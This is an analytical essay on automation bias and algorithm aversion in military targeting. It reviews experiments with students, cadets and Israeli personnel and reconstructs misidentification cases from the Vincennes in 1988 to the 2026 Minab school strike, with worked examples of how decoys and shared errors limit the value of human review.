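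Training reduced errors of commission. Students given ordinary instructions followed 64 per cent of the wrong prompts, and those told to verify every prompt followed 55 per cent. Students who were also taught about automation bias followed 43 per cent, but even this training did not reduce errors of omission. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. Skitka's results fit that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", since the best-trained students still followed more than two in five wrong prompts.

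### False alarms and distrust

People also stop using automation, often because of false alarms. *Humans and Automation* calls this disuse and traces it to designers who set an alarm's threshold without considering the base rate. In the launcher example, 49 of the 67 alarms are false even before the enemy sets out decoys. An operator who ignores every alarm avoids 49 mistakes but also misses the 18 launchers the classifier found.

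Disuse of this kind comes from experience with a particular machine, but algorithm aversion can occur without any such experience. The Australian Army Research Centre put people through realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force and found that they may give no weight to a decision aid's data. The Centre says most researchers assume that people will at least consider the data.

Feeling responsible for the outcome can lead people to reject recommendations as well as accept them. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites psychological research showing that people blame a harmful failure to act less than an equally harmful act. An officer who rejects a correct recommendation to strike may therefore feel less responsible for the result than one who approves a wrong one. This motive to reject is probably weaker in air defence, where holding fire can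 kill the officer's own crew.

### Cadets and civilians

In an earlier survey experiment, published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. The countries were the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Participants were more likely to change their answers when the experimenters described the adviser as thoroughly tested. Automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are especially overconfident.

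Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants first practised telling friendly from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They then saw ten partly obscured aircraft for seven or ten seconds each. After each answer, most received advice and could change their minds. The adviser was either an AI system or a human analyst, and was either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained.

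Cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as civilians. In the paper's summary tables, which cover every trial with advice, the rate was 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians. The paper's text gives lower rates of 6.5 and 11.6 per cent, evidently calculated on a different base. The breakdown by adviser below uses the figures from the text.

| Description of the adviser | Cadets who changed their answer | Civilians who changed their answer |
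|---|---|---|
| AI system | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Still undergoing testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets responded to how well tested the adviser was said to be, but whether it was described as human made no significant difference to them. Neither description made a significant difference to this group of civilians. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of better-calibrated trust among cadets, perhaps because of their training. But the advice in the experiment was right or wrong at random, regardless of how well tested the adviser was said to be. The cadets were following a description that would be useful in real life but was uninformative here, so the result doesn't show that they could recognise a good adviser from its performance.

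Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias by counting the easier trials in which participants switched to wrong AI advice. Cadets did so in 3.9 per cent of their easier AI-advised trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. About half of those trials had correct advice, so the rates roughly double when only trials with wrong advice are counted. A statistical model that adjusts for differences between the groups puts them at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

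The difference could partly reflect skill. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and civilians 52 per cent, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser. A difference remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

The paper also reports that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, occurring in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 per cent of the civilians'. These figures are much too high to take literally. The 229 cadet trials counted as aversion would make up nearly nine in ten of the roughly 258 in which the advice was correct. Since cadets usually identified aircraft correctly in practice, most of them probably already had the right answer and had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that failing to switch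 can reflect confidence in one's first answer. Their count supports the finding that people often kept their answers, but it is poor evidence that they distrusted the machine.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, reports two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Yahli Shereshevsky of the University of Haifa, with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, rebuilt the interface and functions of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting for the experiments. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

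Shereshevsky describes a study in which participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from intelligence officers than when it came from an automated system. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky calls it a single study with clear limitations, but he objects to legal scholars who assume without evidence that people will approve whatever a machine recommends.

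His objection is fair, but officers can prefer human advice and still approve too many strikes. Suppose they approve 80 per cent of wrong recommendations from people and 70 per cent of those from software. They trust the software less but still approve most of its mistakes. To find out whether people rubber-stamp recommendations, a researcher has to give them some that are known to be wrong and count how many they reject.

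### What explanations change

In *Black Box Warfare*, giving participants more information about a recommendation removed the gap between human and AI advice, according to Shereshevsky. The explanations also led participants to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully, according to the abstract. BrainFacts describes hiring research in which showing separate ratings on several factors, instead of one overall score, also helped reduce bias.

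More approval is an improvement only if people approve a larger share of the right recommendations than of the wrong ones. Suppose 80 of 100 recommendations are right and officers approve 60 per cent of both kinds, producing 48 correct strikes and 12 wrong ones. If explanations raise approval of both kinds to 80 per cent, officers are no longer averse to the advice, but correct strikes rise to 64 and wrong ones to 16. If explanations instead raise approval of right recommendations to 80 per cent and lower approval of wrong ones to 30 per cent, wrong strikes fall to six. Closing the gap in approval between human and AI advice doesn't by itself show which of these has happened.

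Research cited by Kahn and colleagues suggests that the best explanations make people think critically and check the advice independently. Simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

The software's explanation of why it classified an object as a target is least useful when the object is a good decoy. If the software lists a launcher's outline, a radar dish and people working around the object, a decoy may have all three. The officer would then have three apparent reasons to approve a strike, all supplied by the enemy. The screen would be more useful if it showed that all three observations came from the same low-resolution video and that no other sensor had confirmed them.

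### How the findings fit together

The experiments gave people different tasks and counted different errors, which may be why their results seem to conflict on whether people trust machines too much or too little.

| Experiment | Task | Comparison | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Monitor a system while doing other work | Constant or varying reliability | People miss more failures of a constant system |
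| Skitka and colleagues | Respond to events while steering | With or without an aid | People miss events when the aid is silent and follow wrong prompts |
| Kahn and colleagues | Identify one aircraft, then see advice | Cadets or civilians, AI or human adviser | Cadets follow wrong AI advice less often |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Approve or reject a strike | AI or human source | Personnel approve fewer strikes based on AI |

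In the two older experiments, the machine took over part of a continuous job, and people could neglect that part without noticing. In the two newer ones, participants decided on each recommendation separately. Kahn and colleagues also made participants commit to an answer before seeing the advice, so everyone had an opinion to compare with it, unlike a student who followed a false prompt without looking at the gauge.

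One operator can therefore make all the errors described here. On a quiet watch, the operator trusts the lack of an alert and misses a launcher. After a run of false alarms, the same operator dismisses a correct one. When software recommends a strike near a block of flats, the operator wants a human analyst's opinion first. The fact that an operator rarely approves risky strikes doesn't show how well they would notice something the software had missed.

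The stakes probably matter too. An officer who approves even an imaginary strike may feel responsible for civilian deaths, whereas a gauge in the red zone has no moral weight for a student in a laboratory. None of the experiments varied the stakes, the workload and the order of advice together, so how much each contributes is unknown.

### What the experiments leave out

The newer experiments may have been too short for complacency to develop. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey, but Parasuraman and colleagues found that vigilance declined only after about 20 minutes of automated monitoring. Kahn and colleagues also could not measure errors of omission, because participants had no chance to overlook something the adviser had failed to mention. The low rate of automation bias they found applies only to errors of commission by people who have just started a task.

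Failures were also much more frequent in these experiments than in most systems in service. The advice to the cadets was wrong about half the time, and Skitka's aid failed on 12 per cent of events. A review quoted by Kahn and colleagues found more automation bias with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Someone who has seen no failure for a year may therefore be less vigilant than any of these participants, but an experiment with one failure a year would be impractical.

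No participant faced real consequences. A cadet who misidentified an aircraft could not get anyone killed, and no missile was approaching while Israeli personnel considered a strike. Real danger could make people more careful, or more willing to accept an alarm if holding fire seemed riskier. Participants also knew that researchers were studying them. A reader of Schneier's post raised this objection and pointed to reports that Israeli operators had approved some targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting on those approvals was probably wrong.

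These experiments had no opponent, which is their most important omission for targeting. In Skitka's experiments the gauges were always right, and in the easier aircraft trials the picture always contained enough detail for a correct answer. The machine's errors were random and unrelated to how difficult the picture was for a person. Anyone who looked carefully could catch them. Decoy builders try to prevent this by changing what the person sees too.

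An opponent could also manipulate how much operators rely on a system. It might leave the system undisturbed for weeks, until operators were used to good results, and then set out all its decoys at once. Or it might cause false alarms every night until operators ignored them, and then move its launchers. Both plans would exploit well-documented habits, but none of these experiments tested how well either would work.

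### When person and machine make the same mistake

A reviewer can be attentive, well trained and free of automation bias, and still add little. Suppose a classifier and a reviewer examine the same images without influencing each other. One object in ten is a decoy, and each misclassifies 5 per cent of ordinary objects and 90 per cent of decoys. Each therefore misclassifies 13.5 per cent of all objects (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 90).

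If the classifier's and the reviewer's errors were unrelated, both would be wrong about 1.8 per cent of objects (13.5 per cent of 13.5 per cent). But the same decoys fool both, so both are wrong about 8.3 per cent of objects (81 per cent of decoys and 0.25 per cent of ordinary objects). The reviewer is right 86.5 per cent of the time when tested alone, but catches only 38 per cent of the classifier's errors.

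The share of false alarms that a reviewer catches is

(1 − *s*) × *c*₁ + *s* × *c*₂

where *s* is the share of false alarms caused by decoys, *c*₁ is the share of ordinary false alarms that the reviewer catches, and *c*₂ is the share of decoys. In the earlier example, a drone surveyed 1,000 objects, 20 of which were launchers, and the enemy then added 60 decoys. Suppose a reviewer catches 80 per cent of ordinary false alarms, such as fire engines, but only 10 per cent of decoys, and never rejects a real launcher.

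| Setting | False alarms | Caught by the reviewer | Precision before review | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold, no decoys | 49 | 39 (80%) | 27% | 65% |
| Original threshold, 60 decoys | 97 | 44 (45%) | 16% | 25% |
| Stricter threshold, 60 decoys | 44 | 8 (18%) | 24% | 28% |

In a trial without decoys, the reviewer would catch four in five false alarms and more than double precision. With decoys, three in four approved targets are still false. At the stricter threshold, the reviewer catches fewer than one in five false alarms, because the classifier has already removed most of the ordinary ones. Improving the classifier can therefore make the reviewer look worse even though the reviewer is doing the same job.

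Automation bias would lower these figures further. If the reviewer followed the software when it was wrong as often as Skitka's students did, the reviewer would catch only 35 per cent of ordinary false alarms, and precision at the original threshold would be 19 per cent. Training that eliminated automation bias could raise precision to 25 per cent. Giving the attentive reviewer a heat reading that exposed 80 per cent of the decoys would raise it to 48 per cent. A second reviewer with the same picture might instead catch four in five of the remaining ordinary false alarms. Precision would still reach only about 28 per cent if the decoys that fooled the first reviewer also fooled the second.

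Other kinds of deception affect people and machines differently. A pattern computed to make a network label a bus as a launcher may not fool a person, so a reviewer could catch most of those errors. But if a pattern or a net makes the software miss a launcher, a reviewer who checks only the alarms won't see that launcher. The students in Skitka's study could still check the gauges when the aid gave no alert. In the launcher example, the classifier misses two of the 20 launchers at the original threshold and six at the stricter one, and reviewing the alarms recovers none of them.

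Agreement between a person and a machine is also weaker evidence than it seems. Of the 80 objects that look like launchers, 25 per cent are real, and the share rises only to 29 per cent among those that the classifier flags and the reviewer approves. Both judgements rest on the same picture, so a commander who treats them as independent confirmation would be far too confident.

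## Identification failures in military operations

Investigators have reconstructed several attacks in which people working with automated systems misidentified an airliner, six allied aircraft and a school. Official investigators published at least part of their findings on the cases before 2026. Public information on the two cases from 2026 is limited to short official statements and press reports that rely heavily on anonymous sources.

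### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed them to the crew. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's formal investigation that summer, could compare the crew's memories with data the system had recorded on tape.

The tapes showed an ordinary flight. The Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport, and climbed steadily along a recognised air route towards Dubai. It answered the ship's IFF query in Mode III, which civil aircraft use. When the ship fired, the airliner was at about 12,000 feet and still climbing.

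The crew had labelled the airliner an F-14, a fighter that Iran flew. One operator had reported a reply in Mode II, which only military aircraft use, but the tapes contain no such reply from the airliner. Fogarty thought the operator had probably left his equipment set to the range of the airport and picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. After the F-14 label spread, some of the crew reported the aircraft descending towards the ship and gaining speed. One later explanation is that the airliner's track number had changed during a data exchange with another ship, and that its old number now belonged to a distant aircraft that really was descending.

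Several officers could have checked the altitude on their own consoles. The displays showed it only as a number, so a busy officer had to compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Someone warned the captain that it might be a commercial flight. A crew member checked the airline schedules but missed the flight, which had left 27 minutes late. The aircraft did not reply to the ship's radio warnings. The captain of the frigate Sides, which was nearby and tracking the same aircraft, judged that it was no threat.

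The airliner was in the air for only seven minutes. The Vincennes's captain had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, while his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. But rechecking an altitude takes seconds, so lack of time doesn't fully explain the mistake.

The crew's decisive error was to misread largely correct data. Intelligence reports had led them to expect an attack, and Fogarty thought that stress and unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major part. He also concluded that the captain had acted prudently on the information his crew gave him. Admiral William Crowe, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, acknowledged in 1992 that the cruiser had been in Iranian waters, which the published report left out. The omission is a reason to distrust the report's account of how the ship came to be in a fight, but the crew's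 account of the altitude and the IFF reply still conflicts with the recordings.

### Patriot batteries, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. In both cases, the Patriot system misidentified the aircraft and the crew accepted the classification.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. Its flight path matched the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The British Ministry of Defence investigated and published a summary in 2004. It found that the criteria were very broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than only those Iraq might have.

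The Patriot crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. The British Ministry of Defence thought the Tornado's IFF equipment had probably lost power without alerting the two men aboard. The battery also had no codes for one of the IFF modes, so the crew could try only the other. Headquarters might have known that a Tornado was returning to base, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and the crew had no direct link to their battalion.

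They had about a minute to decide, and they believed the missile was heading towards them. Their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. According to the ministry, their training had focused on recognising generic threats and had done little to prepare them for false alarms.

On 2 April, near Karbala, a Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Between the two shootdowns, a US F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to his aircraft. He damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

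A 2005 Defense Science Board report on the Patriot's performance found three main faults. Identification friend or foe (IFF) had worked very poorly, as it had in many training exercises before the war. The Patriot, airborne radar and Aegis ships didn't reliably share their tracks, so one unit could know an aircraft was friendly while another prepared to shoot it down. The Patriot also operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

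The board thought a largely automatic system suited the heavy missile attack that the Patriot's designers had expected. But in Iraq, Patriot units engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,500 for each missile. A system that mistook one sortie in 4,600 for a missile would have attacked about as many friendly aircraft as enemy missiles.

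The decisive error in the Tornado case was treating two weak pieces of evidence as strong. The flight path matched a broad category, and an unreliable query went unanswered. A crew that knew how often each of these happened with friendly aircraft would have had reason to hesitate, although a minute's hesitation could have killed them if the missile had been real.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In the Red Sea early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets from the carrier Harry S. Truman. The first missile destroyed one jet as or after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. A year later, the Navy released a 152-page investigation with many of its conclusions blacked out. Air Force Times describes the investigation in detail.

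The cruiser USS Gettysburg should have been able to identify the F/A-18s as friendly through identification friend or foe (IFF) or Link 16, a network that connects ships and fighter aircraft. Link 16 had worsened in the weeks before the incident and regularly dropped out. IFF had broken down repeatedly, and the strike group had done almost nothing about it. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* adds that limits of the ship's radar and problems with the radar on the carrier's E-2D early-warning aircraft made identification harder.

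That evening the carrier's aircraft had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen. Link 16 was down from about six o'clock until just after nine. The Houthis retaliated sooner than the Americans had expected, so commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. This surprised the Gettysburg's captain, who called his superiors to object. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* quotes a US official saying the carrier strike group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones. The jet that the Gettysburg destroyed had been on a refuelling mission.

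People aboard the cruiser USS Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Two jets were labeled "unknown" when they should have been labeled "friendly". According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship then identified the first jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile.

The investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working, together with distractions among the crew on watch. In an invented example, an approaching object has a 10 per cent chance of being a missile before the IFF query and is otherwise a friendly aircraft. A missile never replies. If the equipment works and only one friendly aircraft in 100 fails to reply, silence raises the probability of a missile to 92 per cent. If the equipment is so faulty that half of friendly aircraft fail to reply, silence raises it only to 18 per cent.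 Silence can therefore justify firing or rule it out, depending on whether the crew knows that the equipment is faulty.

The belief that all friendly aircraft had landed made matters worse by lowering the starting odds that an approaching aircraft was friendly. If none are in the air, anything approaching must be hostile or neutral, and missing replies no longer seem odd.

The captain's own team was best placed to correct him, but the investigators found that he had low situational awareness and that his team was unable to help him regain it. At 11.25 p.m. the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on what the group had taken for an enemy missile. A call of "Stop shooting at us" then came over the radio. The officer in charge of the battle watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. Both missiles had left the ship by 11.26, so an order after two or three minutes would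 have come too late for the first two jets. The delay mattered because the Gettysburg had also targeted a third Super Hornet, though it did not fire at it.

The aircrew understood the danger before most people on the ships did. They saw the launch and at first assumed the cruiser was shooting at a drone. When the missile turned towards them, they had only seconds to get out.

The final decision was rushed, but the strike group had had weeks to repair the equipment or at least warn crews not to rely on it. The decisive error was to treat missing friendly replies as evidence of an enemy when the equipment meant to produce them was known to be failing. Investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that people at several levels could have prevented it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment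 could have been 'catastrophic'*. The Navy relieved him of command in January 2025.

Poor preparation helps explain why nobody intervened. The cruiser and the carrier spent nearly 60 per cent of their time at sea apart, and one official said he would have liked a joint exercise longer than two days. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" (subordinates speaking up when they think the captain is wrong) on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group as contributing causes.

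### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026

Friendly fire brought down three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait shortly after seven in the morning on 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war with Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. How the incident happened is much less certain.

Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15s during combat that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). CENTCOM said that Kuwait had acknowledged the incident and that the cause was under investigation, but its brief statement did not name the weapon or describe any identification checks. Kuwait's defence ministry said that its forces had confronted "hostile aerial targets" around dawn, and later said that several US aircraft had crashed.

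Press reports at first disagreed on the weapon. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* wrote that the consensus pointed to a Kuwaiti Patriot battery. But in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, people familiar with the matter said on 3 March that a ground-launched missile was no longer the leading theory and that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter. According to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026), The Wall Street Journal's sources said that a single F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles.

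The physical evidence suggests that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down the three F-15Es. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) describes a video, probably genuine but unconfirmed, that seems to show an F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E. A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the survival of all six crew members suggested a small heat-seeking missile fired from behind. A Patriot missile is therefore a poor explanation, and the incident is weak evidence about the dangers of automated air defence.

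If a Kuwaiti pilot fired at close range, two checks should have stopped him. The former pilot explained that a fighter on air defence first sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. If there is no friendly reply, the fighter's pilot moves closer to identify the aircraft by eye. Even an unidentified aircraft is not a target unless it shows hostile intent. It isn't clear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on.

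A former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ that he could not see how anyone would make such a mistake, unless a ground controller had directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the jets and he had "seen what he wanted to see". He found even that barely plausible. TWZ adds that making the same mistake three times seems highly improbable. If each identification were independent and a pilot misjudged one jet in 100, he would misjudge three in a row only once in a million cases. But a pilot who believed a controller's report that the whole formation was hostile would need to make only one mistake. Another pilot quoted by TWZ suggested the shots might have been deliberate, but no evidence in the published accounts confirms this.

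In 1994, two US F-15 pilots visually checked two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq, failed to identify them correctly, and shot them down, killing 26 people, according to TWZ.

Kuwaiti forces had reason to expect an attack. About 21 hours earlier, an Iranian drone had killed six US soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. According to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), an Army review found that radar had not detected the drone and no alarm had sounded. The soldiers had left their bunkers about 20 minutes before the impact, after a loudspeaker announced the all-clear. The Wall Street Journal's source said that Kuwaiti forces were on edge. The drone attack may have made them more inclined to judge an aircraft hostile, as simulated attacks did with US gunners in exercises, but investigators would have to establish whether it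 affected the pilot.

Binnie (2026) reports in *Iran conflict 2026* that three Iranian pilots appeared on state television on 17 June with their faces hidden and said they had flown two F-5 fighters below 50 feet to bomb Camp Buehring, a US base in Kuwait. They said the raid had confused the Kuwaitis into shooting at US jets. CENTCOM had already mentioned attacks by Iranian aircraft, so a raid is possible. But the pilots dated theirs to the second day of the war, and the F-15Es were shot down on the third, Kuwaiti time. The Iranian pilots also had a motive to claim credit for the losses, and nothing they said shows they knew what the Kuwaiti pilot saw or heard.

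In September 2026 the Congressional Research Service, which prepares reports for the US Congress, counted the three jets as friendly-fire losses, according to *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026). That doesn't explain why friendly forces fired, and neither government has published the result of an investigation. To identify the decisive error, investigators would have to know whether the jets answered an IFF query, what label the Kuwaiti controllers had given them, and how much time the pilot had to look.

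### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, while Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12.

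The school stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International analysed satellite images and found that a wall separating the school from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Military Times. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school had a website and was active on social media.

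The US target record still described the site as a Guard facility. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which supplies information for targeting. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that this database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. People reviewed the building several times after the analyst's note, but nobody corrected the entry.

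The Decoder also cites the New York Times for the claim that the targeting images were seven years old. If so, they date from about 2019, when the walls and the pitch were already there, so the age of the images alone would not explain the mistake. Someone looking for evidence against the label, instead of confirming where the building was, could have seen the school in them.

Intelligence analysts, image specialists, lawyers and commanders normally review a target in turn, so several groups could have caught the error before the strike. According to The New Indian Express, the investigators found that confidence in the military label was high throughout. But if every reviewer started from the same database entry, their agreement was little evidence that the label was correct.

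The military also has an optional procedure called target vetting, in which analysts check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Nobody has said publicly whether analysts vetted this target. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command's civilian-harm team, which cuts had reduced to one person, did not review the site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and it is uncertain whether one would have found the school.

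Software could have compared old and new images, but Albergotti explains that reviewers usually asked for a comparison only after noticing an anomaly. The software was therefore least likely to run where people had missed a change, which is where it would have been most useful.

The analyst's note was at least six years old by the day of the strike, but the final preparations were hurried because the administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Maven, the Pentagon's targeting platform, did in several minutes much of the target-list preparation that had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts. Planners had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets, and US forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. A single team reviewing 1,000 targets one after another for three days without a break would have had a little over four minutes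 for each. The real number of teams isn't public, so this is only an indication of the pressure.

#### Human error or reliance on the machine

One reading of the Minab strike is that people let a record go stale and then failed to check it, a mistake they could have made without AI. Albergotti's sources said that the Guard compound was the kind of fixed target that US staff select long in advance from satellite images and other intelligence, while the military's AI was mostly designed to find unknown or moving targets. Ihor Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, told Military Times that the strike was almost certainly on given coordinates, though he had no inside knowledge.

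The other explanation concerns reliance on Maven. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff relied too much on its AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not explain where this expectation came from. If staff skipped checks because they thought the software had already done them, the software contributed to the failure even if it worked as designed. Jack Shanahan, a former head of Project Maven, warned in Albergotti's article against relying too much on machine outputs and "short-circuiting critical human review". He has also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

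Maven's exact role is unsettled. People involved in the investigation said the site went into Maven with its wrong label and came out among the recommended targets for the first day. The New Indian Express points out that the available reports don't show that AI decided on its own to attack a school. Palantir, which makes Maven, denies responsibility for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts said the government is mainly responsible for the data, but users of such tools often develop expectations that differ from the contract.

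After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the underlying intelligence for reasons to reject a target. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already caught some anomalies. Software can evidently do some of the checking that staff thought it was already doing. But without counts of false warnings and missed errors, outsiders cannot tell how well the function works or whether it would have flagged the school.

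The two readings are compatible because they explain different steps. Human record-keeping explains the wrong label, while haste, the shrunken civilian-harm team and misplaced confidence in Maven may explain why nobody corrected it before the missiles were launched. A correct entry would have removed the school from the list, and in that sense the record was the decisive error. Reliance on Maven is a less certain cause, since reviewers without it might also have trusted the entry.

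Most of this account comes from anonymous officials. Several of the articles draw on the same Bloomberg reporting, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The Pentagon's investigation began in March and has been nearly complete for months, but it was still unpublished at the time of the available reports. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that senior officials intended to withhold it until at least after the November 2026 US elections. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military also delayed a separate intelligence review.

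### What the cases have in common

In the cases with a known cause, the sensors or records showed a real object in roughly the right place, but the object was misidentified.

| Case | What it was | What people took it for | Identity data that were wrong or missing | Time to correct the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Airliner | F-14 fighter | False report of a military IFF reply | Less than 4 minutes |
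| Patriot and Tornado | British strike aircraft | Anti-radiation missile | No IFF reply, no direct link to headquarters | About 1 minute |
| Gettysburg | Two carrier jets | Cruise missiles | Faulty IFF and data link | Weeks to deal with the equipment, probably minutes for the label |
| Kuwait | Three US fighters | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Minab | School | Naval facility | Record that nobody had updated | At least six years after the analyst's note |

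A sharper radar or camera would have done little to prevent most of these errors. A valid IFF reply is good evidence that a target is friendly, but a missing reply is ambiguous. The target may be an enemy, or a friend whose transponder is broken, set to the wrong codes or switched off. Civilians on the ground have no equivalent of IFF, so their protection depends on records, and a building sends no signal that would show its record is out of date.

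In each of these cases, the trouble began when people used their expectations to interpret missing or doubtful data, then treated the result as new evidence for those expectations. The Vincennes's crew expected an air attack, the Patriot crews expected missiles, and the Gettysburg's crew believed that their own aircraft had landed. At Minab, the staff expected a military site because the database described one. None of these expectations was foolish by itself, and three of the four groups had real enemies nearby who were shooting back or had fired missiles.

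Operators have failed both by rejecting what automated systems showed and by accepting it. The Vincennes's crew would probably have held fire if they had trusted the recorded altitude and IFF reply. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado trusted the software's label when they should have doubted it. A general instruction to trust automation more, or less, would therefore have helped one crew and harmed the other. It would be more useful to tell operators which parts of a display are currently reliable. The Vincennes's altitude reading was reliable but the Gettysburg's IFF was not, and crews should have been able to learn this from equipment logs before they had to decide in a hurry.

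More time would have helped in some cases, but it is not enough on its own. Another ten minutes might have saved the Tornado if the battery had contacted its headquarters. At Minab, years passed without a correction because the person who had noticed the change had no connection to the people who chose the target.

None of the accounts shows that the people attacked had tried to deceive anyone. Flight 655 broadcast a civil code, and the school in Minab operated openly beside a wall visible in satellite images. Minab is a case of changed conditions, since the use of the site had changed while its coordinates stayed the same. The cases therefore don't test how these systems would cope with decoys or false signals. They do show that staff can misidentify targets without being deceived, so an opponent trying to cause a misidentification could exploit weaknesses that already exist.

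The two investigations reached different verdicts on similar errors. Fogarty judged that the Vincennes's captain had acted prudently on what his crew told him, while the Gettysburg investigators found that ship's captain had made an unreasonable decision. Both captains faced real attacks and relied on a team that gave them a false picture. The verdicts may differ because of what each captain could have known, because the Navy's standards had changed, or because the victims were Iranian passengers in one case and American aircrew in the other. Accident reports are therefore better evidence of what happened than of how blame should be shared.

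### Why accidents cannot give an error rate

The choice of denominator can change an error rate enormously. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and engaged nine ballistic missiles, so two of their 11 targets, or 18 per cent, were wrong. As a share of the 41,000 coalition sorties, the error rate was about one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which makes the rate about one in a million or less. The 18 per cent figure is closest to what a commander needs when a battery reports a missile, while a pilot flying past a battery needs something closer to the one-in-a-million figure.

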